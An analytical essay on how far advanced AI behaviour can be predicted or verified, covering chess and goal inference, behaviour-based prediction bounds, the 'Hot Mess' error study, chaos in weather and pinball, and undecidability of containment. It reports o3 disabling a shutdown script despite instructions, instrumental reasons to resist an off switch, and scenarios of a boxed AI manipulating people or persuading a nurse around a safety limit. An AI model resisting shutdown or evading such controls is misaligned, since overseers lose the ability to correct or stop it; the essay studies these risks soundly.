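How Yudkowsky should interpret a surprising move therefore depends on his opponent. If Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something good that Yudkowsky missed, so Yudkowsky should become even more confident of losing, whereas if the computer makes it, it is probably a blunder. As one commenter pointed out, an opponent that plays completely at random also makes many surprising moves, and each one makes you more confident that you will win.

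This works only if you already know which kind of opponent you have. Suppose you think a new opponent is 90% likely to be strong and 10% likely to be playing at random. It then makes a move that a strong player would make 1% of the time and a random player 5% of the time. Your confidence that it is strong should fall to 64%. If its past results had made you 99.99% sure, the same move would barely change your confidence. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. People who see a new AI system do something strange in an unfamiliar job often have no record of past results to judge it by, so they can't tell whether the action is skilled or a mistake.

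### What the prediction depends on

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't guess the turns, but you confidently expect to arrive because you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

A commenter compares this to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature will stay near 20°C. The thermostat uses feedback control: it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it, so a cold night changes how long the heating runs but not how warm the room is.

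Some processes have predictable results without any goal. About half of 10,000 coin tosses will be heads, and a ball in a pinball machine will end up in the hole at the bottom. But you can work out those results from the odds at each step. You can't work out Kasparov's results that way, because the randomised computer plays much worse than he does even though, as far as Yudkowsky can tell, the odds for each move are the same.

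Even a very capable system with a known goal can fail if its situation doesn't allow success. A friend driving you to the airport won't get you there if the only bridge is closed, and a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" if more computing power would keep improving on the best solution so far. Chess is rich, but opening a combination lock that gives no hint when a guess is close is not. A superintelligence that could only turn the dial would need about as many guesses as anyone else. Some goals also require forecasting things that may be unpredictable for any intelligence, such as next year's weather.

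### Unknown goals and open settings

A chess engine's programmers define what counts as winning, but nobody writes a goal into a language model this way, so people have to work out what it learned from training. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest on the risks of advanced AI, imagine a robot that trains by finding a red square in a maze. It learns to do this perfectly, but when someone releases it into the world with a pot of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had actually learned to prefer red floors.

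Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that knowing a system's goal can't replace predicting its behaviour, because you would have to predict its behaviour to find out its goal. This goes a bit too far, since you can learn what a friend wants from what they have done before, without predicting what they will do next. But the robot's behaviour in the maze can't show which goal it has, because both goals lead to the same behaviour there. You would need to have seen the robot with paint, or to have some way of examining what it learned.

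Some predictions might hold even when the goal is unknown, because many goals share intermediate steps. If you don't know where a driver is going, you can still guess that they will buy fuel on the way. Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence. In Arbital's example, an AI that knows it has an off switch, and would achieve less if someone used it, has a reason to prevent this whatever its goal is. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Other researchers think that conflicting instructions may explain some results of this kind.

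The argument is better as a warning than as a forecast, because a lot depends on how ambitious the AI's unknown goal is. An AI with a small task may have no use for more money or computing power, just as a driver going to the next street won't stop for fuel. Developers can also try to make the AI value accepting shutdown.

The setting in which a system acts can also be unfamiliar. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent uncontainable when people can't fully imagine or search its options. A chess engine is uncontainable to a novice within the game, but the novice can be sure it won't knock the board over. The problem is more severe when the agent also knows facts that people don't. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might have understood a plan to run river water over the walls, but would not have understood a drawing of an air conditioner, even though it was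 the better solution.

A chess game can end only in a win, a loss or a draw, so predicting the winner tells you nearly everything that matters about the result. In an open setting, a correct prediction that a system will achieve its goal can leave out most of what people care about. If a company tells a very capable AI to increase profits, they will probably rise, but the AI might raise them by designing a better product or by hiding a defect in the old one.

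A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an early online debate, argued that people could still draw some simple conclusions about minds far beyond their own, much as ants can predict some of what humans do. That seems right, but people might still fail to predict actions that would greatly affect them, just as ants can't predict when someone will build a road over their nest.

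### What an observer can learn from behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much someone could predict about an AI in a new environment just by watching it in an old one. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their main results make generous assumptions:

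- The AI acts as if it had a model of what causes what.
- Its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the old environment.
- It always chooses the option that it expects to serve its goal best.
- The observer knows the goal and has unlimited data from the old environment.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

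Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I'll label A and B here only as names for the columns of a simple comparison:

| Patients in the old environment | Share of all patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 40% | One half | All |
| High blood pressure | 60% | One third | One third |

The AI then moves to a hospital where every patient takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. Everyone whose blood pressure was already normal recovered with B, but the patients who used to have high blood pressure may not, because they may differ in other ways that the second drug doesn't change. Nobody has seen how they respond to A or B once their blood pressure is normal, so the AI could believe anything about it.

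The observer can still put limits on how much better the AI thinks B is. Among the 40% whose blood pressure was already normal, B cures an extra half, which is 20% of all patients. The other 60% might all do better with A or all do better with B. In the AI's view, B's overall advantage therefore lies somewhere between 20 − 60 = −40 percentage points and 20 + 60 = +80. That range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. In this simple case the general rule is:

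a − (1 − q) ≤ B's advantage ≤ a + (1 − q)

- q is the share of patients who were already in the new condition.
- a is the extra share of all patients that B cured within that group.

If 90% of the patients had started with normal blood pressure and recovered at the same rates, B's advantage would be between 35 and 55 points, and the AI would certainly choose B. An AI becomes more predictable as the new environment gets closer to what the observer has already seen. Watching it in several environments also narrows the range.

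Weaker assumptions widen the range of possible outcomes. If the AI's beliefs about the old environment can be slightly wrong, the lower limit in the example falls from −40 points to about −55. If the AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the real one in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers, the limit is −64. The observer can't rule out any decision if they don't know how the AI's goal relates to the official one, or if they know that something about the environment will change but not how.

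These are worst-case limits because they allow for every set of beliefs that fits the data, however strange. An observer who can't rule out treatment A might still reasonably bet on B. The limits also apply only to observers who watch from outside. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing more about the causes at work tightens the limits, and they hope their results will encourage work on the models of the world that AI systems use.

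### Consistent and random errors

Real AI models don't always choose the same option when they face the same question twice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error comes from this inconsistency. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors are all random.

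The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, answered science and general knowledge questions, fixed software and responded to questions about AI safety. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups of attempts were about equally accurate.

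The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors became less random on easy questions but stayed about as random or became more random on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (random error), so they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

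Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry.

Critics think this reads too much into the measure. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) points out that a model can have high error-incoherence and still rarely make errors. A model that passes a software test nine times in ten has an error of 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. A model that passes once in ten tries has an error-incoherence of only 10%. A commenter added that random behaviour can be the best strategy, as it is in many games. One of the study's authors replied that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications, especially for superintelligence, and that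 "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about long reasoning. On many questions, a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the answer options than a short one. Answers would then vary more after longer reasoning because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Sohl-Dickstein, another of the study's authors, defends the general approach and expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. But newer models can complete much longer tasks than the models in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier, so total error on a task of a given length has probably fallen a lot, whatever share of it is random.

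Random errors make an AI's overall results easier to predict. If an AI fails at 5% of jobs independently, its operator can expect about 50 failures in 1,000 jobs, and will rarely see fewer than 35 or more than 65. The operator can also run the AI several times and combine the answers. In the study, averaging groups of answers reduced variance in proportion to the size of the group but left bias unchanged. Combining answers doesn't help with an action that nobody can undo, such as sending money to the wrong account. A consistent error might make all 1,000 jobs fail in the same way, and running the AI again would repeat the mistake.

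A system that behaves somewhat randomly can still be harmful. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with ten times the capability and half the coherence would still be five times as effective.

### Could the problem be insoluble?

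Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that nobody can prove in advance that a highly intelligent system is safe. Besides an argument from undecidability, which covers all programs at once, they offer one about intelligent systems in particular:

1. No intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons.
2. A procedure for proving an AI safe would have to be simpler than the AI, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could run the procedure on itself.
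3. The AI would then know for certain something about its decision before making it, which contradicts the first step. So there can be no such procedure.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this leaves room for merely probable predictions. People often know, without thinking it over, that they probably won't have ice cream for dinner. But with so much at stake, they want probabilities with provable margins of error, and doubt that anyone can provide them. They cite a theorem from 1970 that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls. A controller for an advanced AI might then have to be as complex as the AI, and just as hard for people to predict. However, the theorem is about the best possible controllers, and simpler ones can work without such a model, as a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without a model of the weather.

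The first step also seems too strong. Someone who can't decide between pasta and ratatouille can still be certain that they won't get a dish the restaurant doesn't serve. Designers can use the same idea to verify a property of a system without predicting what it will do. They prove a statement of this form:

for every input x, the output f(x) has property P

Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives a patient a drug, and a simple program between the two reduces any request above 5 ml an hour to 5 ml an hour. An engineer can prove, without knowing how the AI decides, that the program never passes on a larger request. Claude's proofs about open-source software libraries are similar, since they cover every input up to a certain size. A computer can also check a mathematical proof that no person could have predicted. Arbital similarly argues that an AI designing its own successor would have to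 approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, so it would need to reason about all the successor's possible actions at once.

The hard part is choosing which property to prove. "At most 5 ml an hour" is easy to define, but "never harms the patient" depends on the patient's illness, their other drugs and what counts as harm. A proof about the program also doesn't rule out an AI persuading a nurse to give the drug by hand.

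Strict limits can also block actions that are needed. A pump limited to less than 6 ml can't give that dose to a patient who needs it in an emergency. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to make a superhuman system safe would also make it clearly less capable, and that competition would lead people to build the more dangerous versions.

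## What chaos puts beyond prediction

Forecasts of a chaotic system can fail even when the forecaster understands the system perfectly, because small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. This limits long-range predictions of the weather and of a ball's path in a pinball machine. Some writers argue that it also limits what any AI could do, however intelligent.

### How errors grow

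While the error in a forecast of a chaotic system is still small, it grows on average like this:

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

- δ₀ is the error in the starting measurement.
- δ(t) is the error in the forecast after time t.
- λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is how fast errors grow. They double every 0.69/λ.

Let Δ be the error at which the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The prediction horizon T is the time it takes to get there. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives:

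T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, each extra day of foresight multiplies the precision needed by the same factor. Suppose errors double every day, and a forecast of a storm's position is useless once it is wrong by 1,000 km. A forecaster who starts with an error of 1 km can forecast ten days ahead. Measuring ten times as precisely, to within 100 m, adds only 3.3 days, and adding another 3.3 days requires measuring to within 10 m. Forecasting a month ahead would require knowing the storm's starting position to within a millimetre.

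A more intelligent forecaster can correct mistakes in the equations and get more information from the same instruments. But once the equations are right, only better measurements can extend the forecast, and each improvement extends it by less than people might expect.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works through an example with a simplified pinball table, which has no friction and no slope. Three round discs stand in a triangle, and the player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between discs is 5 cm. To see how errors grow, imagine two balls that travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart:

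1. They hit the first disc at slightly different points. Because the disc is curved, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point, and the difference is an angle of at least d/R.
2. A ball leaves a disc at the same angle at which it arrives, so the balls' new directions differ by twice as much, at least 2d/R.
3. They travel at least a distance L to the next disc. By then they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

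Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. The next table shows how soon the uncertainty exceeds the radius of a disc, at which point nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc.

| Starting uncertainty | Bounces until it exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| The width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 22 |

After 12 bounces, an uncertainty of one atom's width in the ball's position grows to 2.4 cm. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path any further, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to know the ball's starting position more precisely than the width of an atom.

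That overstates the quantum limit. The uncertainty principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones, and for an 80-gram ball the limit is nearer 10⁻¹⁷ m. The LIGO observatories, which detect gravitational waves, track the movements of 40-kilogram mirrors to far less than the width of an atom. The last row of the table is therefore closer to the true limit. But ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces, so the argument barely changes. In a real machine, dust and vibration would ruin the forecast much sooner.

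### The argument against unlimited foresight

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply this reasoning to an intellect with unlimited memory and computing power. It would still face some uncertainty because its instruments would have finite precision, its theories might fail in untested conditions, and outside forces and the thermal motion of atoms would disturb whatever it was studying. These small uncertainties grow in a chaotic system, so Heninger and Johnson conclude that even this intellect could reach only a low level of skill at some tasks.

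A superintelligence might barely beat a person at a task for two reasons. Even the best possible performance may be poor, as with predicting the path of an untouched pinball, or the task may be so easy that people already do it perfectly, as most adults do with noughts and crosses. Heninger and Johnson accept that many other tasks leave plenty of room to exceed human ability.

Predicting the particular course of a chaotic system is different from predicting its statistics. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but weather records show roughly how many wet days to expect. A farmer choosing a crop or an engineer designing a drain mostly needs the statistics, and a superintelligence might be much better than people at working them out.

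In some systems even the statistics are hard to predict. Heninger and Johnson describe two cases:

- In a multistable system, the long-run behaviour depends on how the system starts. In some climate models, for example, the same amount of sunlight can produce either a mild Earth or one covered in ice. A forecaster who can't tell which state a system will settle into doesn't know which averages to use.
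- In a non-stationary system, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Imagine a casino that replaces its dice every night with new ones, weighted according to where a pinball lands. Records of last week's throws would be little help tomorrow.

Some patterns can remain predictable even in a chaotic system, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. But such patterns are hard to find, and knowing them doesn't let us predict the details that chaos makes unpredictable.

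### Where the two-week limit comes from

The usual estimate is that detailed weather forecasts will never reach more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, which extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere whose errors doubled every five days.

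People often credit the figure to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who in 1969 gave a different and more worrying reason for a limit. If errors simply grow exponentially, better measurements always extend the forecast, even if only slightly. But the atmosphere contains motions of every size, and small ones change faster than large ones. An error in a single cloud can grow within an hour and then spread to the storm around it.

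Some made-up numbers show what follows. Suppose errors take five days to spread from weather systems 1,000 km across to systems 2,000 km across, and each halving in size makes this step a third shorter. The time for an error to spread from the very smallest motions is then:

5 + 3.3 + 2.2 + 1.5 + … = 15 days

If forecasters knew everything about the weather except features 125 km across or smaller, they could predict it 12 days ahead. If they missed only features 16 km across or smaller, they could predict it 14 days ahead, and no improvement in their instruments could extend this beyond 15. Meteorologists call this limit the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the ordinary exponential growth of errors.

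It isn't clear how well this describes the actual atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim cite recent criticism that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, as Lorenz later acknowledged. More complete models give somewhat longer limits. One study found that cutting today's starting errors by 90% would extend forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other studies, errors stopped growing after 17 days at middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Two weeks is therefore a rough estimate that could be off by several days.

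### Has AI broken the limit?

Vonich and Hakim think the true limit could be much longer. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and ran it from 732 starting times in 2020. For each, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecast match the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they also adjusted the conditions to match up to 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days.

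Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the adjustments required knowing how the weather would turn out, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge. They claim that suitable starting conditions exist, which would be surprising if two weeks were a strict limit.

However, the adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's own mistakes as well as errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted starting conditions into a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. GraphCast is also chaotic, with small errors that double about once a day, so tiny changes to its starting conditions can lead to very different weather a month later. Someone who already knows what the weather was can search for a change that reproduces it. Matching the weather at every step is harder than matching only the last day, so the result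 is still interesting, but it is weak evidence that anyone could forecast a month ahead.

AI models may also leave out the rapid growth of tiny errors that creates Lorenz's limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 12 neural networks of the same design on a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, made good forecasts, in which tiny errors grew slowly. Networks given the full data reproduced the very rapid growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

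Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this explains why AI weather models are so accurate. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions, whose errors would quickly spread. They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather. The version that uses 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps did so for only two. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one in the toy atmosphere, because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and has more chances to make mistakes of its own.

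A model like this can make excellent forecasts and still give a poor estimate of how far ahead prediction is possible. Researchers often estimate this limit by running a model twice from slightly different starting points and seeing how long the two runs stay close. If the model leaves out the fastest-growing errors, the runs will stay close for too long, and the estimated limit will be too high.

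Newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts may have the same weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them and concluded that they struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth. The clearest failure was NeuralGCM, whose forecasts began with too little variation in small-scale winds and never developed enough. But the other three began with about as much as a conventional model, whose small-scale variation was already at its maximum, so they had little growth to reproduce. All the forecasts also started from a single day in June 2021.

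### An extra day of hurricane warning

Forecasts can improve a lot without getting past the limit set by chaos. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, its AI model's three-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's path, strength and wind extent were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An improvement of that size usually takes about a decade.

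The model has also done well on storms that formed after it was built. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, by 10 September 2026, it had predicted that season's storm tracks more accurately than any other public model and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The season's average is good evidence of the model's accuracy, though a single storm proves little.

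Extending a three-day hurricane forecast by a day doesn't show that anyone can forecast a hurricane's path a month ahead. A better model can remove some of the errors in a three-day forecast, but the remaining errors still grow. Weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate for decades. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because forecasters have used exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder. If so, even a large jump in forecasting ability would extend forecasts by days, not months.

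A day can still matter a great deal to a city that has to evacuate. Google DeepMind also runs 1,000 possible scenarios for each cyclone, up to 15 days ahead. If a town gets hurricane-force winds in 200 of them, its mayor can plan for a 20% risk. Further ahead, the scenarios spread out until they are no more informative than records of past seasons.

### Keeping a system out of chaos

Expert pinball players do consistently well by mostly avoiding the parts of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic. Heninger describes how they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers, and repeat this. Heninger argues that players can't plan to do consistently well if they can't predict the ball.

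Heninger treats this as support for the ceiling, since even experts have to avoid part of the board. Critics reply that the 12-bounce limit applies to predicting a ball that nobody touches and doesn't limit the score. The critics are right, because a player who can make the same safe shot a thousand times doesn't need to predict the ball's path among the discs.

An agent can also damp chaos that it can't avoid. Suppose a magnet under the board could correct the ball's path to within 0.1 mm after every bounce. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next disc, and the magnet would then reduce it to 0.1 mm. This feedback control needs a forecast of only one bounce at a time. With fast enough corrections, the ball could stay between the discs for thousands of bounces. Fusion experiments also use feedback control, adjusting magnets thousands of times a second to hold a hot plasma in place,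 although the plasma inside remains turbulent.

Controlling a system by feedback requires a sensor, a way to push the system, and enough time to act. An AI that could predict the weather perfectly for a week still could not move a hurricane without either something powerful enough to push it or a way to find and use the moments when a small push is enough.

### Steering with small pushes

The sensitivity that makes chaotic systems hard to predict can also let people control them with less effort, because a small push can have a large effect. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that uses this sensitivity. A chaotic system contains many repeating patterns that it could follow forever, but they are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. The controller waits until the system comes close to a useful pattern, then makes a tiny adjustment on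 each cycle to keep it there.

A simple formula for an animal population shows how the method works:

next year's population = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, and r is the growth rate. When r is 3.9, the population is chaotic. It would stay constant at x = 0.744, but any small departure from that value grows 1.9-fold each year, alternating between above and below it. A population of 0.749 would be far from 0.744 within about six years.

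Suppose a wildlife manager can change r slightly, for instance by providing more or less food. Near 0.744, raising r by 0.01 raises next year's population by about 0.0019. If the population is e away from the target of 0.744, the manager has to change r by about 10e to bring it back the next year. A population of 0.749 needs an increase in r of 0.05, little more than 1%. A manager who can't change r by more than that has to wait until the population happens to come within 0.005 of the target, which typically takes around a hundred years. After that, small yearly changes are enough to hold it there.

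NASA used the same kind of sensitivity to steer ISEE-3, an old spacecraft with little fuel left. In the early 1980s, NASA sent it past the Moon several times, so that small engine burns led to large changes in its path. In 1985 it flew through the tail of a comet.

These examples involve few variables and well-understood dynamics. The controller has to know what each push will do, and a system as complicated as the atmosphere has far more ways to drift off course. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, which also published the pinball example, says people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds but would need to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grow.

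### What happens when contact ends

After a controller stops making corrections, the earlier ones still affect what happens, but their effects become as unpredictable as everything else. If the wildlife manager stops adjusting the food supply, a difference of one part in a million will grow until the population is chaotic again after about 20 years.

This undermines one kind of story about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes an AI, locked in a box, that says something to make its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a long chain of events that ends, as the AI intended, with factories capable of killing everyone. Such a plan requires predicting every reaction in the chain in advance, which even an unlimited intellect couldn't do if any link is chaotic enough.

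The objection doesn't work against an AI that stays in contact, because it could talk to the same person every day, notice when the plan was going wrong and try something else. It could also leave behind a program or persuade a helper to make the corrections, so cutting off its communications would limit its control only if nothing else was pursuing the same goal on its behalf. Other people and machines can make corrections too, and a weaker opponent that reacts every minute may be able to undo the work of a stronger one that can act only once a week.

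### Would chaos also stop people?

Humans plan effectively despite chaos, so chaos alone doesn't make effective planning impossible for AI. Farmers feed billions of people even though nobody can forecast next summer's rain. They irrigate fields, store grain, plant several crops and buy insurance, so that food supplies and farmers' incomes depend less on the weather.

Chaos could keep an AI close to the human level only if people had already found nearly all such methods and nearly everything that is predictable. That is hard to believe when an AI model has just added a day to hurricane forecasts that experts had worked on for decades. Heninger and Johnson make the weaker claim that intelligence remains useful in a chaotic world but brings diminishing returns. Returns do diminish in how far ahead anyone can forecast, but less clearly in what a forecaster can achieve, because one extra day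 of warning can save a city.

### Foresight and advantage over people

A limit on foresight applies to everyone, so it doesn't determine how far one competitor can outperform another. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that this advantage should be smaller for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and everyone relies on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

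AI Impacts doubts this conclusion. Finding good rules of thumb also takes intelligence, and chief executives may score lower because companies choose them partly for other qualities, such as charm. The argument gives a reason to expect a smaller advantage in some jobs, but it doesn't show that the advantage would be close to zero.

A small advantage can be decisive when it repeats. Suppose two traders each place even-money bets on 1,000 separate events that are almost pure chance. One is right 50% of the time and the other 55%, which is the best anyone could do. Neither can predict any single event with much confidence, but the better trader has about a 99.9% chance of making money overall, while the other is as likely to lose money as to make it.

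Heninger and Johnson's claim about prediction therefore holds despite these objections. No realistic intelligence could forecast the exact weather on a given day next year, and some human behavior may be unpredictable for similar reasons. Their claim about skill holds for tasks where an agent has to act once and then wait. It is much weaker for tasks where the agent can watch, correct its mistakes or choose an easier route, and in these tasks chaos alone gives people little protection against a system that measures more accurately and reacts faster than they do.

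## What computation puts beyond prediction

Some questions about computer programs have no general method of solution, and others have one that would take longer than the age of the universe. This is true even for someone who has a program's code and input, which together determine what it will do. Forecasts of chaotic systems, by contrast, fail because nobody can measure the starting state precisely enough.

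### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will finish, while one that counts up from one and stops at zero never will. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell the difference in every case. The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that Checker takes the code of any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether the program would finish on that input.
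2. Write another program, Contrary, that takes the code of a program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would finish if its input were its own code. If the report is "finishes", Contrary runs forever. If the report is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. Give Contrary its own code. If Checker reports that Contrary finishes, it runs forever, and if Checker reports that it runs forever, it finishes. Checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

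More intelligence wouldn't make undecidable problems solvable. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that known physics offers no way to compute anything that Turing's simple model of a computer couldn't compute with enough time and memory. Quantum computers solve some problems faster, but they can't solve the halting problem either.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever outputs "yes". No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is less than 100 lines long.

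### Can anyone check a superintelligence for harm?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI safety. They imagined a procedure that takes an AI's program and its information about the world, and decides whether running the program would harm people. To show that no such procedure can exist, they took an arbitrary program T, sealed off from the outside world, and built a new program that does two things:

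1. Run T.
2. When T finishes, harm people.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered a program that runs another program, T, and then harms people. It harms people only if T finishes, so anyone who could always detect harm could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They then assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and concluded that nobody can guarantee that it will be contained.

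The proof is correct, but it only rules out a checker that works for every program, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers need to check only the programs they intend to run, and they can write those programs to be easier to check.

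CSER also points out that an AI that could run any program needn't do so. This reply is weaker now that coding agents routinely write and run new programs, though their operators can still limit how long those programs run and which files they can access.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are the programs of a given size that do the most before stopping. No procedure can identify them for every size, but people have solved some cases. In 2021 nobody knew the answer even for programs with five internal states, because about 40 of them seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge published a computer-checked proof that the longest-running five-state program that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

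A checker can also avoid approving harmful programs if it is allowed to reject any program it can't verify. Its only errors are then rejections of harmless programs. The best case that Alfonseca and colleagues describe, a small but positive error rate, applies to a checker that must answer yes or no correctly for every program. The proof language Coq accepts only programs it can confirm will finish, so it also rejects some that would have finished.

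*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI from parts with proven properties and making sure it always stops. If its input also has a fixed length, someone could in principle test every possible input, but this is feasible only for the smallest systems. An input of only 300 bits, about 40 characters of text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

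Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any that fail with a harmless default. Every output is then certain to pass the check, but somebody still has to define harm well enough to program it. An agent also produces a long series of outputs, and a program that checks them one at a time could pass every step of a harmful plan.

Fox raises a different objection, that Rice's theorem doesn't automatically apply to containment because containment depends on more than input and output. A machine that writes a secret in its memory and then erases it can have the same outputs as one that never does, but someone inspecting the memory before the secret is erased could steal it. Fox seems right about Rice's theorem, but the objection doesn't make a universal checker possible. Alfonseca and colleagues' main proof doesn't use the theorem,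 and a program that runs T and then reveals a secret leads to the same contradiction.

When an AI rewrites itself, a proof about the old version may not hold for the new one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive an AI's next change to itself. Having a second AI check the first doesn't help, since the second would need checking too. The paper concludes that lasting guarantees are possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

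That conclusion doesn't apply to some useful guarantees. The drug pump's limit of 5 ml an hour would still hold if the AI behind it rewrote itself every day, as long as the AI couldn't alter or bypass the program that enforces the limit. Developers could also allow an AI to install only changes that come with a proof that the guarantee still holds. This would block some safe improvements because no one could find proofs for them.

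### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, which means nobody can work out the result in far fewer steps than the process itself takes. In his best-known examples, a fixed rule produces each new row of black and white cells from the row above.

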